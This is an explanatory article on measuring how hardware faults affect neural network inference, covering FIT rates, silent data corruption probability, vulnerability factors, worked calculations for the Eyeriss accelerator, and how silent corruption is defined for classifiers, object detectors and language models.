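# Failure-in-time rates and silent data corruption probability as measures of the reliability of neural network inference

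## What do a FIT rate and a silent data corruption probability measure?

A computer chip occasionally makes a calculation error because a stray particle has flipped a stored bit or part of the chip is defective. If the chip is running a neural network, the error may have no effect, or it may change the network's answer. Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, illustrate the second case with a self-driving car that should recognize a truck ahead and brake. A flipped bit in the chip causes the network to label the truck a bird, and the car may brake too late. The program doesn't crash or give a warning. The driving scene is only an illustration, but the team found many such misclassifications when they deliberately corrupted values in simulated runs.

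A silent data corruption (SDC) occurs when a hardware fault changes a network's output and nothing signals an error. Engineers describe this risk with two numbers. The failure-in-time (FIT) rate is the number of failures per billion hours of operation, which a manufacturer needs in order to estimate how many trucks its cars will misread in a year. The SDC probability is the chance that a fault, once it has happened, changes the output unnoticed. A designer needs it to judge how well a network tolerates flipped bits.

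### The hardware and its faults

A neural network consists of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights fixed during training and adds up the products. A simple function then turns each sum into an activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. Nearly all the computation is multiplication and addition, so chips for neural networks contain large arrays of multiply-accumulate units, circuits that multiply an activation by a weight and add the product to a running total. When Li and colleagues scaled Eyeriss, an accelerator with a public design, to a 16-nanometre manufacturing process, the scaled design had 1,344 processing engines, each of which performs multiply-accumulate operations.

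Between steps, latches inside the units hold values briefly, on-chip buffers hold weights and activations that the chip will reuse repeatedly, and main memory, on separate chips, holds the rest. The location of a flipped bit matters because the hardware reads a latch once but may use a weight in a buffer for many calculations before replacing it.

The effect of an error also depends on which bit flips. The common 16-bit floating-point format has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. Flipping the lowest fraction bit of 0.5 changes it to about 0.5005, while flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to 32,768.

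A particle strike that flips a bit is a transient fault, or soft error. It changes the stored value without damaging the chip, so the next value written to that cell will be correct. A permanent fault is a lasting physical defect. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) attribute such defects to wear and manufacturing variation. They simulate the defects as points stuck at 0 or 1 in the circuit of a data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit), the type of chip that runs many large networks.

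Faults can also be intermittent, with errors that come and go, often because of a lasting defect. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) describes defects in individual devices that cause errors only at certain temperatures or levels of use. Errors can also depend on the data. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of defective GPUs at ByteDance, reports devices that pass general stress tests but fail on particular training inputs. Repeating a calculation on the same chip may therefore give the correct result, which makes a defect easy to mistake for a one-off particle strike.

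### What becomes of a fault

If a bit flips in a buffer holding a weight, the network's final output may well stay the same. The chip may overwrite the weight before using it again. Or the bad weight may produce a bad activation that the network then discards, because pooling layers keep only the largest value in each neighbourhood and the activation function ReLU sets every negative number to zero. A fault that leaves the final output unchanged is called a masked fault. In AlexNet, one of the image classifiers that Li and colleagues tested, pooling and ReLU removed about 84% of faults before they reached the last layer.

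The buffer may also have an error-correcting code (ECC), extra stored bits that let memory detect and repair some flips. If the hardware restores the weight before any calculation uses it, the fault counts as corrected. A typical code can detect two flips in the same word but not correct them, so the chip raises an alarm and the outcome is a detected unrecoverable error (DUE). Crashes usually count as DUEs too, because they are obvious. Some researchers count hangs separately. Tung and colleagues record a hang when a program runs for more than twice as long as the fault-free run they use for comparison.

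If the flip escapes all of this and still changes the answer, the truck becomes a bird. That is the SDC.

Silent failures can be nearly as common as noticeable ones. Across their simulations of permanent faults, Tung and colleagues counted about 25,000 SDCs and 28,000 DUEs and hangs. The simulated GPU had ECC on its caches and memory, but ECC only protects values after they are stored. If an arithmetic circuit computes a wrong sum, the memory stores it with a valid code. The ratio should not carry over to a deployed classifier, because the test programs were single operations such as a matrix multiplication, and any difference in the output memory counted as an SDC. Many small numerical errors would not change the object a classifier names.

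### Failures per billion hours

One FIT is one failure per billion device-hours. Device-hours are added across devices, so a million chips running for 1,000 hours each make a billion device-hours. A chip with a rate of *F* FIT has a mean time to failure of 10⁹ / *F* hours. Intel's *Failure Rates*, a documentation page for the company's reprogrammable chips, gives the example of a design with 5,000 FIT, which has a mean time to failure of 200,000 hours, or nearly 23 years.

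In that example, Intel counts every soft error as a failure, harmful or not. Li and colleagues use the same unit but count only SDCs. The two figures could differ by orders of magnitude on one chip, so a FIT rate is close to useless without a statement of which failures it covers.

Calculations with FIT normally assume a constant failure rate, so that an hour in a chip's third year carries the same risk as an hour in its first. *Methods for Calculating Failure Rates in Units of FITs* (2021), from the semiconductor industry's standards body, JEDEC, applies only to failures that occur at a constant rate. Real products meet this condition for part of their lives. The reliability handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, describes a "bathtub" curve: failures are frequent in the first weeks or months, settle at a steady level for most of the product's useful life, and rise again as parts wear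 out. A constant FIT rate describes the steady period. At 10 FIT, the mean time to failure is 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years. No chip will last that long; the figure describes how rarely failures occur in a large population of chips during their steady years.

The assumption of a constant failure rate fits soft errors well, because particles strike old and new chips alike. The rate does depend on the chip's location, since neutron strikes vary with altitude and latitude, and Intel's software reports its estimates for New York at sea level. The assumption fits permanent faults less well. According to *SDCs in the Wild*, silent errors often appear late in a GPU's life because of ageing, when the failure rate is no longer constant.

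A further assumption is that failures are independent, so one failure does not change the probability of another. If failures are independent and occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the number of failures in a period follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of no failures in *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*).

This is also why the rates of separate parts add. Take a chip with two parts, whose rates are λ₁ and λ₂, and count the chip as failed if either part fails. The chip gets through *t* hours only if both parts do, and the chance of that is

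e^(−λ₁*t*) × e^(−λ₂*t*) = e^(−(λ₁+λ₂)*t*),

exactly the chance for a single part with rate λ₁ + λ₂. An engineer can thus add up the FIT rates of latches, buffers and everything else on a chip, and then of all the chips in a fleet. NIST attaches a condition, that the first failure of any part brings down the whole. Redundant designs break it. If three copies of a circuit vote on each result, one wrong copy does no harm, and the plain sum overstates the risk.

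Li and colleagues cite a limit of 10 FIT on soft-error failures from ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, for the chip that runs a self-driving car's network. A chip at that limit, running around the clock, has roughly a 1 in 11,400 chance of failing in a year. A fleet of 100,000 such chips has a rate of 100,000 × 10 = 1,000,000 FIT, which is a million failures per billion hours, or one per 1,000 hours. On average, a chip in the fleet fails about every six weeks, or nearly nine times a year, but the time between failures varies. Under the Poisson model, a given stretch of 1,000 hours has a 37% chance of no failures and a 26% chance of two or more.

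Permanent faults can concentrate failures in one chip without changing the fleet's average. If a single defective chip accounted for all nine of the year's failures, the fleet would still average 10 FIT per chip, but that rate would not describe the defective chip or the other 99,999.

### A probability, given a fault

Li and colleagues define SDC probability as the probability of an SDC given that a fault has affected some program-visible state. To estimate it, they corrupted one value per run, thousands of times, and counted the runs in which the network's output changed. For most of their results, a changed output means a different top-ranked label. If 30 runs out of 3,000 end that way, the estimate is 1%. This probability is not a rate over time, and the experiment doesn't measure how often such faults occur in the field.

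Comparing designs by SDC probability can mislead, as two hypothetical chips show. Chip A has 1,000 faults per billion hours, of which 1% cause an SDC. It therefore produces 10 SDCs per billion hours, which is an SDC FIT rate of 10. Chip B has far more unprotected memory and has 20,000 faults per billion hours, of which 0.2% cause an SDC, so its SDC FIT rate is 40. Chip B's SDC probability is one fifth of chip A's, but it produces four times as many silent errors.

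The probability of silent data corruption can fall without the program becoming any safer. *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors* (Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk, 2015) gives the example of a tiny program that prints "Hi". It runs for eight processor cycles and uses 16 bits of memory, so a single bit flip can occur at 128 combinations of time and place. Flips at 48 of these corrupt the output, which gives a failure probability of 37.5%. When four instructions that do nothing are added at the start, the number of combinations rises to 192. The same 48 still corrupt the output, so the failure probability drops to 25%.

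They found a less artificial case in their own earlier work, where checksums and duplicate data had cut the share of faults that caused a failure in a test program from about 13% to just over 1%. The number of failing combinations still rose more than fivefold, because the hardened program took 32 times as long to finish and used nearly twice the memory. "Failure" here includes crashes and timeouts as well as SDCs, and the comparison is per completed run. Based on the same data, the hardened program would fail less often per hour of running. Anyone who stops counting failures per fault must therefore still choose between counting them per hour and per task, and a FIT rate counts them per hour.

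Research papers confusingly use "SDC rate" for both quantities. In *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020), which introduces the protection method Ranger, it means the percentage of transient faults that cause SDCs. *Fault injection analysis of Real NVP normalising flow model* (2025) uses the term the same way, as do Li, Hari and colleagues in their 2025 retrospective, *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, although they had called this "SDC probability" in 2017. But *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports the results of radiation experiments on GPUs as FIT rates, and its "SDC rate" is a frequency over time.

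The two usages can produce figures that look alike. The Ranger paper reports an SDC rate of around 20% for LeNet, a small network, before protection, meaning that about one fault in five changes the output. The neutron study finds that switching on ECC lowers the SDC rate of YOLOv1, an object detector, by 21%, meaning about a fifth fewer silent errors in the same time. An author usually means a probability if the denominator is the number of injected faults, and a rate if it is hours of operation or particle exposure.

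## How is a FIT rate calculated from an SDC probability?

In the comparison of chips A and B, each chip had a single fault count and a single SDC probability. A real accelerator has several kinds of storage, which differ in size and in how much harm a flipped bit does. Engineers therefore work out the silent errors from each component separately and add them up. In the form that Li and colleagues use,

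FIT = Σ (raw fault rate × component size × SDC probability),

where the sum runs over the chip's components and the result is an SDC FIT rate. The raw fault rate is the number of bit flips per billion hours in each megabit of storage, whether or not they matter. Multiplying it by the component's size in megabits gives the component's faults per billion hours, and the SDC probability keeps only the faults that change the output. A 2-megabit buffer with a raw rate of 20 FIT per megabit, for example, has 40 faults per billion hours. If 5% of them change the output, the buffer adds 2 FIT to the chip's total.

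### The vulnerability factor

The formula predates neural network accelerators. Processor designers multiply each part's raw fault rate by its architectural vulnerability factor (AVF), a term that dates from 2003. The AVF is the probability that a fault in that part causes a visible error in the program's final output. The branch predictor, which guesses which instructions will come next, has an AVF of zero because a wrong guess slows the program but never changes its result. The program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction, has an AVF of nearly 100%. Most parts fall in between. Simulations of an Itanium-like processor gave average AVFs of 28% for the queue of waiting instructions and 9% for the execution units.

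Designers can estimate an AVF without injecting faults by tracking how much of the time each storage cell holds a bit that correct execution needs. A cell that holds such a bit 30% of the time has an AVF of 30%. Any bit counts as needed unless the analyst can show otherwise, so the method gives an upper bound. For a neural network the bound would be very loose, because nearly every bit of every weight takes part in the calculation but most flips leave the top label unchanged. Shah, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots*, describe a similar difficulty with chips that plan the movements of robot arms, where whether a bit matters depends on where the obstacles are. Researchers on accelerators therefore mostly estimate the probability by corrupting values and watching the output.

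An AVF covers every strike on a structure, including strikes on cells that hold nothing useful at the time, whereas the SDC probability of Li and colleagues excludes those strikes. Suppose a network fills half of a buffer. Half of the strikes then hit empty cells, so multiplying the whole buffer's size by a probability measured on live data gives twice the correct FIT rate. The calculation has to use either the number of bits in use or a probability averaged over all the bits, including idle ones.

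Makers of reprogrammable chips handle this by counting bits. The calculator behind Altera's *SEU FIT Report* gives three FIT rates, one for all the bits on the chip, one for the bits that a particular design uses, and one that allows for error correction. Altera calls the rate for all bits "highly pessimistic" because even a full design leaves much of the wiring unused. According to AMD's *SEU and Soft Error Rate Measurements*, 5% of flips in the memory that stores the wiring layout disturb a typical design, and no more than 10% do in the worst case.

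The sum also covers only the components the analyst includes. Li and colleagues include latches and on-chip buffers but exclude main memory, the host processor, the connections between them and the accelerator's control logic, and they consider only soft errors. *Applying Architectural Vulnerability Analysis to Hard Faults in the Microprocessor* (Bower, Hower and colleagues, 2006) proposes a separate vulnerability factor for permanent faults in processors. A broken adder can corrupt every addition it performs, so the probability that one bit flip does harm is a poor estimate of the defect's effect.

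### The Eyeriss figures, reworked

Li and colleagues applied the formula to their 16 nm version of Eyeriss, with a raw rate of 20.49 FIT per megabit. The largest memory is the global buffer, which all the processing engines share. It holds 784 KB, or 6.125 megabits, so it has 6.125 × 20.49 ≈ 125.5 faults per billion hours. When the chip runs ConvNet, a small image classifier with five layers, 69.70% of the faults in this buffer change the top label, which gives 87.5 FIT. When it runs AlexNet, only 0.16% do, which gives 0.20 FIT. The memory and the particle strikes are the same in both cases, so the more than 400-fold difference comes entirely from the SDC probability.

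Each processing engine also has three small memories of its own: the filter memory for weights, the image registers for inputs and the partial-sum registers for running totals. The table gives the published probabilities and FIT rates. The sizes of these three memories are inferred from the published FIT rates.

| Memory | Total size | Raw faults per billion hours | ConvNet: SDC probability, FIT | AlexNet: SDC probability, FIT |
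|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global buffer | 784 KB | 125.5 | 69.70%, 87.47 | 0.16%, 0.20 |
| Filter memory | 591 KB | 94.5 | 66.37%, 62.74 | 3.17%, 3.00 |
| Image registers | 31 KB | 5.0 | 70.90%, 3.57 | 0.00%, 0.00 |
| Partial-sum registers | 63 KB | 10.1 | 27.98%, 2.82 | 0.06%, 0.006 |
| Sum | | 235 | 156.6 | 3.2 |

The same sum comes to 2.8 FIT for CaffeNet, which is very similar to AlexNet, and 3.9 FIT for NiN, which has twelve layers. The latches in the arithmetic units would add 0.84 FIT for ConvNet and less than 0.01 for each of the other networks, so almost all of the calculated FIT rate comes from the buffers.

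Some of the small FIT entries are based on very few SDCs. The team injected 3,000 faults into each buffer, and NiN's SDC probability of 0.03% for the global buffer comes from a single run that ended in an SDC. That result is compatible with a true probability of nearly 0.2%, which would raise the entry from 0.04 to about 0.23 FIT. NiN's total would barely change, because the filter memory accounts for nearly all of it.

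The filter memory figures have a more serious inconsistency. The published rate of 62.74 FIT for ConvNet follows from about 591 KB of memory, but the paper lists 1,344 processing engines with 3.52 KB of filter memory each. That is about 4,730 KB, which would give about 500 FIT. The smaller total matches 168 engines, the number in the original 65 nm chip. The image and partial-sum registers also match 168 engines.

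It is unclear which figure is wrong. The original chip had 168 engines with 0.344 KB of filter memory each, or about 58 KB in total. The team scaled up the number of engines and the sizes of the buffers by a factor of eight. If that was meant to give eight times as much filter memory overall, the total should be about 460 KB, which is fairly close to the 591 KB behind the published FIT rates. The parameter list instead has eight times as many engines with about ten times as much filter memory in each, which makes the total about 82 times as large. The published FIT rates may therefore be close to those of the intended chip, and the error may be in the list.

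If the listed sizes are right, though, ConvNet's total rises from 157 to about 640 FIT, and the other three networks go from under 4 FIT to between 22 and 31, which would put them well above the 10 FIT automotive limit. Someone who copies only the FIT rates into a safety argument would not notice the discrepancy. It's worth repeating the multiplication before reusing any published FIT rate, since it takes only a few minutes. If the memory size, raw rate or SDC probability is missing, readers can't check the FIT rate or adjust it for a different chip.

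### Where the raw fault rate comes from

Li and colleagues extrapolated the figure of 20.49 FIT per megabit from a neutron experiment by Adam Neale and Manoj Sachdev on static memory (SRAM, the type used for on-chip buffers) made in a 28 nm process. Neale's doctoral thesis, *Design and Analysis of an Adjacent Multi-bit Error Correcting Code*, describes what is probably the same device, a 75-kilobit test memory irradiated at the TRIUMF laboratory in Vancouver. Neale and Sachdev published a result of 157.62 FIT per megabyte. Li and colleagues found a mistake in this result, which Neale and Sachdev acknowledged in private emails, and corrected it by a factor of 0.65. They then projected the corrected result to 16 nm using a trend line in Neale and Sachdev's paper.

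The size and direction of that projected change depend on whether "MB" means megabyte, as printed, or was a slip for megabit, and the arithmetic works equally well either way. If 157.62 is a rate per megabyte, the corrected rate is 157.62 × 0.65 / 8 = 12.8 FIT per megabit, and reaching 20.49 at 16 nm takes a 1.6-fold rise, which makes newer memory more vulnerable per bit. If it is a rate per megabit, the corrected rate is 102.5 FIT per megabit, and 20.49 is exactly one fifth of that, which makes newer memory much less vulnerable per bit.

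Measurements suggest that the error rate per megabit falls with newer manufacturing processes. AMD publishes rates from chips that it left running at various locations and altitudes, adjusted to New York. For the general-purpose memory blocks in its reprogrammable chips, the rate was 42 or 72 FIT per megabit at 28 nm, depending on the product family, and 15 at 16 nm. *Characterization of Single Bit and Multiple Cell Soft Error Events*, a study of SRAM from several generations, also found fewer upsets in newer processes. The drop was especially large with FinFETs, transistors built around a thin raised fin that collects less of the charge a particle releases.

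The rate has not fallen smoothly since. AMD's memory blocks stayed at 15 FIT per megabit from 16 nm to 7 nm, although the 7 nm figure has an uncertainty of 50%. Over the same step, the company's denser UltraRAM memory fell from 10.2 to 2.0. Narasimham, Montoya and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Trends and Bias Dependence of SRAM SER* that SRAM became less vulnerable per bit between 5 nm and 3 nm, reversing the trend from 7 nm to 5 nm, so an extrapolated raw rate can get even the direction of change wrong.

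Because the raw rate multiplies every term, the Eyeriss totals scale with it in direct proportion:

| Raw rate | FIT per megabit | ConvNet, total FIT | AlexNet, total FIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 16 nm | 20.49 | 157 | 3.2 |
| AMD memory blocks, 16 nm and 7 nm | 15 | 115 | 2.3 |
| AMD UltraRAM, 16 nm | 10.2 | 78 | 1.6 |
| AMD UltraRAM, 7 nm | 2.0 | 15 | 0.3 |

These rows change only the raw rate and keep the same design. A real 7 nm accelerator would probably have far more memory, which could cancel the gain. Every total changes by the same factor, so the order of the networks stays the same. Shah and colleagues, who reused the 20.49 figure four years later for their robot chips, likewise note that the choice of raw rate affects their absolute FIT rates but not their comparison of protection methods.

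Two careful measurements of the same memory may still differ in what they include. Traces of radioactive material in a chip's packaging emit alpha particles. AMD lists the error rate from these particles separately from its real-time rates, and its estimator adds the two. For the 16 nm memory blocks, the total is 15 + 7 = 22 FIT per megabit, which happens to be close to 20.49.

A particle may also flip several neighbouring bits at once. *Soft Error Rate Test Methodology for Advance Process Nodes Under Neutron Beam* (Gupta, Lo and Callegari, 2024) describes how NVIDIA measures raw rates on dedicated test chips, counting events rather than flipped bits. According to Neale, events that upset several adjacent cells can make up more than 30% of the total below 45 nm. An engineer who multiplies a count of events by an SDC probability from single-bit flips is treating a three-bit upset as a one-bit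 upset, so the resulting FIT rate may be too low.

The error rate also depends on the stored data and the supply voltage. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, one design of flip-flop, a circuit that stores a single bit, had a much lower error rate when it held a zero. Narasimham and colleagues report that the error rate of 3 nm SRAM depends exponentially on voltage, which designers are tempted to lower to save energy. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a memory that keeps the sign and exponent of each number under strong error correction and leaves the least important fraction bits unprotected. In the formula, these two groups of bits are separate components. Error correction removes most of the faults from the sign and exponent bits, and the SDC probability for the unprotected bits is close to zero.

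Mubarik and colleagues' configurations for ordinary soft errors all stay below 10 FIT. A version that also runs the unprotected part at a lower voltage has a mean time to failure of about 900 years, or 7.9 million hours. That is a rate of about 127 FIT, more than twelve times as high as any of the others.

### From hours to inferences

People who run a model often want to know how likely a single answer is to be wrong. A billion hours are 3.6 × 10¹² seconds, so if one inference takes *t* seconds,

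SDC probability per inference ≈ SDC FIT rate × *t* / (3.6 × 10¹²).

The approximation holds as long as the resulting probability is far below 1. At an assumed 10 milliseconds per inference, ConvNet's 157 FIT gives a probability of about 4.4 × 10⁻¹³, or one silent error in 2.3 trillion inferences. AlexNet's 3.2 FIT gives about one in 110 trillion.

These figures are far smaller than the SDC probabilities in the FIT formula. A fault in the global buffer changes ConvNet's output well over half the time, but a given inference is almost certain to be right because a fault is very unlikely during those 10 milliseconds.

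One chip running continuously at this speed completes 8.6 million inferences a day, and 100,000 chips complete 864 billion. At ConvNet's rate, a fleet of that size would have a silent error every two to three days. AMD's *Reliability Estimation* warns against confusing a deployment's total with the risk to one unit, which does not depend on how many units the company ships.

The conversion assumes that the chip runs inference continuously and that each fault corrupts at most one inference. A chip that computes for only a tenth of the day produces fewer wrong answers per day than a FIT rate for continuous operation implies. The error can be much larger if a single fault corrupts many inferences.

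### Faults that stay in memory

A flipped bit in a latch is gone almost at once, but one in a stored weight can last much longer. If the chip loads its weights once and uses them for a day, every inference after the bit flips uses the corrupted weight.

As Shah and colleagues point out, the usual formula assumes that a soft error affects only one execution and that the chip reloads its storage before the next. This assumption often fails for their robot chips. Each chip stores the volume of space that a robot arm would sweep through in each of its possible movements, then checks those volumes against the obstacles the sensors detect. An SDC here is a missed collision. The stored volumes don't change between checks, so most of the designs keep them on the chip. For these designs, Shah and colleagues multiply the FIT rate by *N*, the number of executions between reloads.

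They set *N* to 3,600 because reloading that often adds at most 1% to the power consumption. One design reloads its data for every check, so its *N* is 1 and its FIT rate is only about 0.1. They also studied a larger version that keeps its data on the chip. It has 256 times as many collision-checking circuits and the same SDC probability per fault. By their formula, the extra circuits multiply the FIT rate by 256 and the longer reuse multiplies it by 3,600. Together they raise it by a factor of about 920,000, to the order of 100,000 FIT.

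The factor *N* is too high, because a particle can strike at any moment between two reloads and, on average, half of the executions have already run by then. For *N* = 3,600, a fault affects about 1,800 executions on average.

Multiplying by *N* also changes what counts as a failure in the FIT rate. If a faulty weight gives the wrong label for 1% of images and stays in memory for another 1,000 inferences, it will cause about ten wrong answers. The chance that it causes at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%, if the images are independent. An engineer could count this as about ten failures (the wrong answers) or as one (the harmful fault), and express either count in FIT.

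The effect is very large for a classifier that stays loaded all day. Suppose a chip has 10,000 faults per billion hours in its weight memory, and each fault changes 1% of the answers on average. If every fault affected only one inference, the SDC FIT rate would be 100, and at 10 milliseconds per inference, the chance of a silent error in each inference would be about 3 in 10 trillion. If the chip instead reloads its weights once a day, it performs 8.64 million inferences between reloads, and a fault affects half of them on average. The chance of a silent error in each inference then rises by a factor of 4.3 million, to about 1 in 830,000.

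Those errors come in rare bursts, which the average doesn't show. A fault strikes this chip's weights about once in eleven years and causes about 43,000 wrong answers that day. Nearly all other days have none. The Poisson model therefore describes the faults but not the wrong answers, since a single fault causes so many of them. Reloading the weights every hour instead of every day would cut the average number of wrong answers by a factor of 24, but it wouldn't prevent any faults.

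How far this applies depends on the network's size. If the weights don't fit in the on-chip buffers, the chip has to replace them during each inference, so *N* = 1 is a fair assumption for the buffers. The full set of weights is then stored in main memory, where an uncorrected flip can last until the operator reloads the model.

### Work completed between failures

A FIT rate also doesn't measure how much work a chip does in an hour. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and Sentieys (2022), in *Experimental evaluation of neutron-induced errors on a multicore RISC-V platform*, account for this with the mean executions between failures, which is the mean time between failures divided by the program's running time. They count both SDCs and DUEs as failures. They exposed GAP8, a small low-power chip, to a neutron beam while it ran five programs, including a neural network that reads handwritten digits.

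The network completed the fewest executions between failures, 2.2 × 10¹⁰, and a matrix multiplication completed the most, 8.2 × 10¹⁰. A program that resizes images completed only about 40% more than the network. Its error rate was not high, but each run took 9.1 seconds. Converting these results back into failures per hour gives about 33 FIT for the network, 13 for the resizing program and 12 for the matrix multiplication. The resizing program and the multiplication therefore fail at nearly the same rate per hour, although the multiplication completes 2.7 times as many executions between failures.

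The same division can reverse the ranking of two chips that run the same network. Suppose chip C has an SDC FIT rate of 100 and takes 20 milliseconds per inference, while chip D has a rate of 200 and takes 5 milliseconds. Chip D fails twice as often per hour, but it completes an average of 3.6 trillion inferences between failures, compared with 1.8 trillion for chip C. On a fixed job, such as labelling a billion photographs, chip D will therefore make half as many silent errors on average. If both chips run continuously for a year, chip D will make twice as many errors on average but complete four times as many inferences.

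If both chips process 30 frames per second from a camera, chip C is busy 60% of the time and chip D 15%. If only faults during a calculation can cause silent errors, chip C produces 60 silent errors per billion hours and chip D 30. But particles can also flip bits in weights stored on a chip while it is idle. If the errors come mainly from those weights, and both chips reload them equally often, finishing each frame sooner gives chip D no advantage. The comparison then depends on how many bits flip in each chip's weight memory and how many of those flips cause silent errors.

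## When does a changed output count as a silent data corruption?

Counting silent errors requires deciding which changes to the output are errors. For an ordinary program, the usual method is to compare the output bit by bit with that of a fault-free run and count any difference as an SDC. This is misleading for an image classifier, which produces a ranked list of labels with a confidence score for each. A fault may change the last digit of one score without affecting anything the rest of the system uses.

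Li and colleagues measured how many harmless differences a bit-by-bit comparison detects. They injected faults into different layers of AlexNet and compared the values at the end of the last layer with those from a fault-free run. Of the faults in the first layer, 19.38% changed these values, compared with 1.63% of those in the fifth. Only about 5.5% of the faults that changed the values also changed the final ranking, so a bit-by-bit comparison would report roughly 18 times as many SDCs as a comparison of rankings. Most alarms from a safety system that runs every calculation twice and compares the bits would likewise be for differences that don't change the label.

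### Four criteria for classifiers

The team therefore defined four criteria, each of which compares a faulty run with the fault-free run on the same image:

- **SDC-1:** the top-ranked label is different.
- **SDC-5:** the top-ranked label is not among the fault-free run's top five.
- **SDC-10%:** the confidence score of the top-ranked label differs by more than 10% from its fault-free value.
- **SDC-20%:** the same score differs by more than 20%.

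Suppose a network labels an image "truck" with a confidence of 0.80, and a fault lowers the confidence to 0.70. The score has changed by 12.5%, so this counts as an SDC-10% but not as an SDC-1, SDC-5 or SDC-20%. If the fault instead moves "bus" from second place to first, it causes an SDC-1 but not an SDC-5. Li and colleagues consider SDC-1 the most critical, because later stages of a system typically use only the top label.

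For faults in latches, the four criteria gave nearly the same probability in the networks that choose among 1,000 labels, but quite different probabilities in ConvNet, which chooses among only 10. A rough calculation shows why, assuming that a fault that changes the top label picks the new one at random. With 1,000 labels, only 4 of the 999 alternatives were in the fault-free top five, so 99.6% of SDC-1s are also SDC-5s. With 10 labels, 4 of the 9 alternatives were in the top five, so only 56% of SDC-1s are also SDC-5s. ConvNet's new label was, according to the paper, "highly likely" to stay in the top five, which suggests that faults in ConvNet tend to promote labels whose scores were already close to the highest.

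The confidence criteria, SDC-10% and SDC-20%, gave quite high probabilities for ConvNet because its scores are more sensitive to small errors. In the 1,000-label networks, a fault that changed the top label usually also changed the confidence score by more than 20%. NiN ranks labels without confidence scores, so only SDC-1 and SDC-5 apply to it.

The criteria agreed for three of the four networks, all but ConvNet, so the team used SDC-1 for the rest of the paper, including the buffer results behind ConvNet's 157 FIT. ConvNet's FIT rate would be lower under SDC-5, since every SDC-5 is also an SDC-1 but not the reverse. The lower rate would not be very reassuring, because with only ten labels, "bird" may well be among the network's top five guesses for a truck, and mistaking the truck for a bird would not count as an SDC-5.

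### Missed and displaced objects

An object detector draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each box a label and a confidence score. A fault may remove one box and leave the others intact. Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware faults that matter*, propose a criterion that applies to each image as a whole. They first match the predicted boxes with the real objects. A box matches an object if it has the right label and the area where the two overlap is at least half of the total area they cover. Unmatched boxes count as false positives and unmatched objects as misses.

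An image counts as an SDC if the fault changes its number of false positives or misses. If the fault produces an infinite or undefined value during the calculation, the image counts as a DUE instead, because software can easily detect such values.

Under this criterion, a fault that shifts a box causes an SDC only if the box's overlap with the pedestrian becomes too small, which adds one false positive and one miss. Neither number changes if a fault makes the network miss one pedestrian but detect another that the fault-free network had missed, so that image does not count as an SDC. If the fault only adds the new detection, the image does count as an SDC, even though the output has improved.

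Researchers usually score detectors by average precision, which pools the boxes from all images and ranks them by confidence. Qutub and colleagues found that this measure can overstate or understate the effect of faults. When they flipped single bits in the weights of the YOLOv3 detector and ran it on driving images from the Kitti data set, average precision fell from 89.4% to 34.4%. Yet in an example with the same detector and data set, the predictions changed in only 3.2% of 1,000 images. The faults added an average of 59 false positives to each corrupted image, with confidence scores close to 1, so those boxes went to the top of the pooled ranking.

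Another detector, Faster R-CNN, showed the opposite pattern. Its average precision changed by no more than about 0.8%, but faults in its weights silently corrupted its output for 1.5% to 1.8% of the images. On Kitti, it lost nearly 30% of its correct detections in those images on average.

The team also considered how long an error lasts in video. They simulated permanent faults in YOLOv3 and counted a false object only if it persisted in at least 10 of 15 consecutive frames (half a second of video). Such "ghost" objects resulted from 1.8% of faults in activations and 3% of faults in weights. When the ghosts also had to cover more than 15% of the image, the figures were 0.9% and 2.9%. Adding the size requirement therefore made weight faults about three times as likely as activation faults to count as errors, up from less than twice as likely.

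### Changed tokens and wrong answers

A language model writes text as a series of tokens, each a word or part of a word. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, count any token that differs from the fault-free output as an SDC. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, instead measure how often the model completes a task correctly, checking multiple-choice and maths answers against the official ones and running generated programs through tests. If a fault changes "The answer is 12" to "It is 12", Chai, Liu and colleagues would count an SDC, but Huang, Di and Li would still mark the answer correct.

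The choice of definition matters most when only a small part of the text determines the score. In the multiple-choice tests of Huang and colleagues, the first generated token determines the answer, so faults after that token had almost no effect on accuracy, even when they changed the rest of the text. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, report a similar gap between changed text and changed scores in translation. They tested a model that sends each token through only some of its sub-networks, and injected faults into the layers that choose those sub-networks. About 37% of the runs had at least one changed token, but two standard scores for translation quality fell by only about 2%.

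A single changed token can still change the final answer. In one maths example, a fault changed a plus sign to a minus sign, and the final answer was wrong.

Comparing tokens also requires a fixed reference output, which language models often don't have. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token, and the software usually draws the next one at random. Two fault-free runs with the same prompt can therefore produce different text. If they have a 95% chance of drawing the same token at each step, they will agree on all of the first 100 tokens only 0.6% of the time. Nearly every fault-free run would then count as an SDC when compared with another.

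Huang and colleagues avoid this with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Repeated fault-free runs should then give the same text, so any difference in a faulty run should come from the fault. Small differences in the computation can still change an answer, however. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how far a small decision-making model can shrink before its decisions change, cites tests in which restarting the software, switching to another inference engine or grouping the inputs differently changed some answers. The fault-free and faulty runs therefore need the same set-up, and repeated fault-free runs can show how many answers change without a fault.

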